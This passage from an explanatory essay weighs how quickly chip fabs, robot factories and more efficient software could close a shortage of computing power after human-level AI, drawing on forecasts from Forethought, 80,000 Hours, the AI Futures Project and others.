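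The last row uses a three-year wait because Denain and Rivière think factories run by people could make a few million humanoids a year three years after a surge in demand. After that, it uses Forethought's initial doubling time of about a year for robot-run industry. Robots do poorly in this example because they arrive late and then only match the pace at which chip output was already growing. If the growth rate of robot-run industry doubled with every three doublings of its size, the stock would reach its target about six months sooner.

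Robots would matter more if the shortage were larger. A thousandfold shortage would take ten doublings to close, or about ten years at one doubling a year. With the same three-year wait and the same acceleration, robot-run industry would close it in a little over seven years. But this assumes that no single input limits growth. In the discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one commenter suggested that chip production might become the bottleneck after the fourth doubling instead of the first. A tenfold expansion would be finished by then, but a thousandfold one would still need six more doublings.

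The slower cases in the table are somewhat optimistic, because 80,000 Hours expects a chip to last only four to six years. Electricity could also run short. AI data centers use about 1% of electricity today, so ten times as many chips of the same kind would need about 10%.

### Why the first expansion would be slow

Companies have to deploy AI on building sites and manufacture robots before either can speed up construction. They would therefore have to build the first new fabs and robot factories with the chips they already had and mostly human crews. For this reason, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the industrial explosion to start fairly gradually, although they think AI could speed up the start by designing the robots and managing the people who build them.

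Binder expects investors to compete for machinery and construction workers at this stage, and thinks more people might work in factories during the boom. A data center developer might therefore find it harder to hire electricians just after human-level AI arrives than just before.

A shortage of chips probably wouldn't stop AI from directing these workers. Building a gigawatt of data centers every week would take about 430,000 people if each gigawatt needed as much labor as in Abilene. OpenAI alone could have run about seven million copies of GPT-5 in 2025, so giving each worker one copy would have taken about 6% of its computing power. If a human-level system needed ten times as much computing power per copy, that figure would rise to about 61%, and several workers might have to share a copy.

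Directing people would speed up a single fab only modestly, though. In the earlier example, doubling the output of every crew took 6 months off a 38-month schedule. If new fabs opened after 4 years instead of 4.5, the stock of chips would grow tenfold only about five months sooner.

Robots could make a large difference without doing everything. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people could move to that task from the other 19. But early gains would be much smaller. By the same arithmetic, if robots could do only one task in 20, moving the people who used to do it would raise production by about 5%. Retraining also takes time, since a warehouse worker can't become an electrician in a month.

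The first expansion would be easier if human-level AI arrived later. The 80,000 Hours article says AI progress will quite likely slow after 2028, as computing power gets harder to expand, and then speed up again in the 2030s. By then, companies would have far more robots and robot factories for AI to use than they would in 2028.

### Software that needs fewer chips

The least realistic assumption in the tenfold example is that software stays the same. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that processing a million *tokens*, the small pieces of text that language models work with, cost $20 with GPT-3.5 in late 2022. Less than three years later, a better model cost about $0.04 for the same number of tokens. They estimate that the cost fell roughly tenfold a year.

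80,000 Hours gives a smaller gain, about threefold a year, based on estimates of how efficiently companies train models. It notes that prices may have fallen faster partly because AI companies accepted smaller profits. The table shows how long companies would take to get ten times as much work out of all their chips at either rate, or with no improvement in software.

| Yearly gain in work done per chip | If chip output stays level | If chip output doubles every year |
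|---|---|---|
| None | 13 years | 3.3 years |
| Threefold | 1.5 years | 1.3 years |
| Tenfold | 0.8 years | 0.8 years |

Even at the lower rate, software improvements would make up for the shortage in about 18 months without any growth in chip output, half a year before an upgrade ordered on the first day would be finished. If software keeps improving at roughly this pace, faster construction would do very little to relieve a tenfold shortage.

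However, these gains apply to a fixed level of ability, and MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that people tend to use models close to the best available. If each new model needs more computing power than the last, companies may stay short of chips even as older models get cheaper to run. Lower prices would also encourage companies to use AI for more things, so the number of copies they want could grow well beyond the original tenfold.

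A shortage would also reduce the total value companies get by a smaller proportion than it reduces their supply of chips, because they would use the chips they had for the most valuable work. If a tenth of the work were worth $200 an hour per chip and the rest $20, companies with a tenth of the chips they wanted could still get more than half of the total value.

More efficient software helps much less with physical work. A robot may need fewer chips to control it, but somebody still has to make its motors and gears. Construction and manufacturing speeds would therefore limit the use of AI in warehouses and on farms and building sites for longer than in offices.

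### How far the gap would close

The Astral Codex Ten blog post *My Takeaways From AI 2027* separates obstacles that slow AI progress itself, such as a shortage of computing power, from obstacles that slow automation, such as regulation and the time it takes to build factories. People who take both kinds seriously tend to expect gradual change over decades, in which AI gets slightly better, automates slightly more of the economy (including chip factories), and then improves again.

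Forethought expects software to speed up first and industry to follow, because AI can work on software without waiting for robots. But on a Forethought podcast, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger for industry than for software. 80,000 Hours gives one reason. Software progress can feed on itself only if doubling research effort at least doubles software quality, and MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of this kind of accelerating progress at about even. For industry, it is enough that twice as many robots and factories can make about twice as much. On this view, the gap could grow while software improves faster than industry, then shrink once robots can build robots.

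*AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, has a much faster timeline. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and special economic zones are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028. People still do much of the early building. The AI directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses, and high salaries attract workers who have lost their jobs. The robot economy doubles in less than a year because it can buy what it lacks from the rest of the economy.

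A million robots a month is 12 million a year, more than the 5–10 million that Denain and Rivière consider plausible three years after demand takes off. The AI Futures Project expects a superintelligent planner to convert existing factories much faster than human managers could. The planning may go that much faster, but Tesla's car factory in Shanghai took eight months to build, and that was unusually fast. One year is enough time for roughly one generation of new factories, so the scenario works only if nearly all the conversions go well the first time.

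In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines this as AI so useful that a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming. The new date is still more than a year later than in *AI 2027*. The reasons given for the change concern software progress, so they don't suggest faster factory construction. If capable AI arrives earlier but construction takes as long as before, the gap between capability and deployment grows.

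The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a newer scenario, which the group presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040 and to limit robot production. World output still grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, doubling roughly every 16 months. The gap between capability and deployment stays open because the governments choose to deploy AI and robots more slowly than they could.

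Dario Amodei thinks AI would get around outside limits only over time. If he is right, superintelligent planning would shrink the gap slowly at first, even if AI eventually removed most of it. A cleverer planner might save a chipmaker waiting for an EUV tool a few weeks this year, and over ten years it might help develop a different way to print chips.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that construction is the main obstacle. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did in factories, because people and organizations are slow to change how they work. Factory owners got the full benefit of electric motors only after they had rearranged their buildings and retrained their workers. If AI spreads the same way, building data centers twice as fast would mostly give companies chips before they were ready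 to use them.

Binder disagrees. He expects AI that can do any job to spread more like skilled new workers than like a new machine, because employers could give it tasks as they would a new employee. He also notes that people have taken up generative AI faster than they took up personal computers or the internet. In his view, slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion by a few years at worst, a small delay compared with the uncertainty about whether such AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Much of this disagreement is about what the AI can do, because a system that learns a job by itself could fit into an existing office, while one that needs constant checking would force the office to reorganize around it.

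Chip rental prices are some evidence that a shortage of working chips is a bigger obstacle in 2026 than organizations' slowness to use them. Dylan Patel says some AI companies have agreed to rent years-old H100s for up to a dollar an hour more than the chips cost to own and run. If slow adoption were the bigger obstacle, chips should be cheap to rent. However, AI companies may want many of these chips to train new models, not to serve customers.
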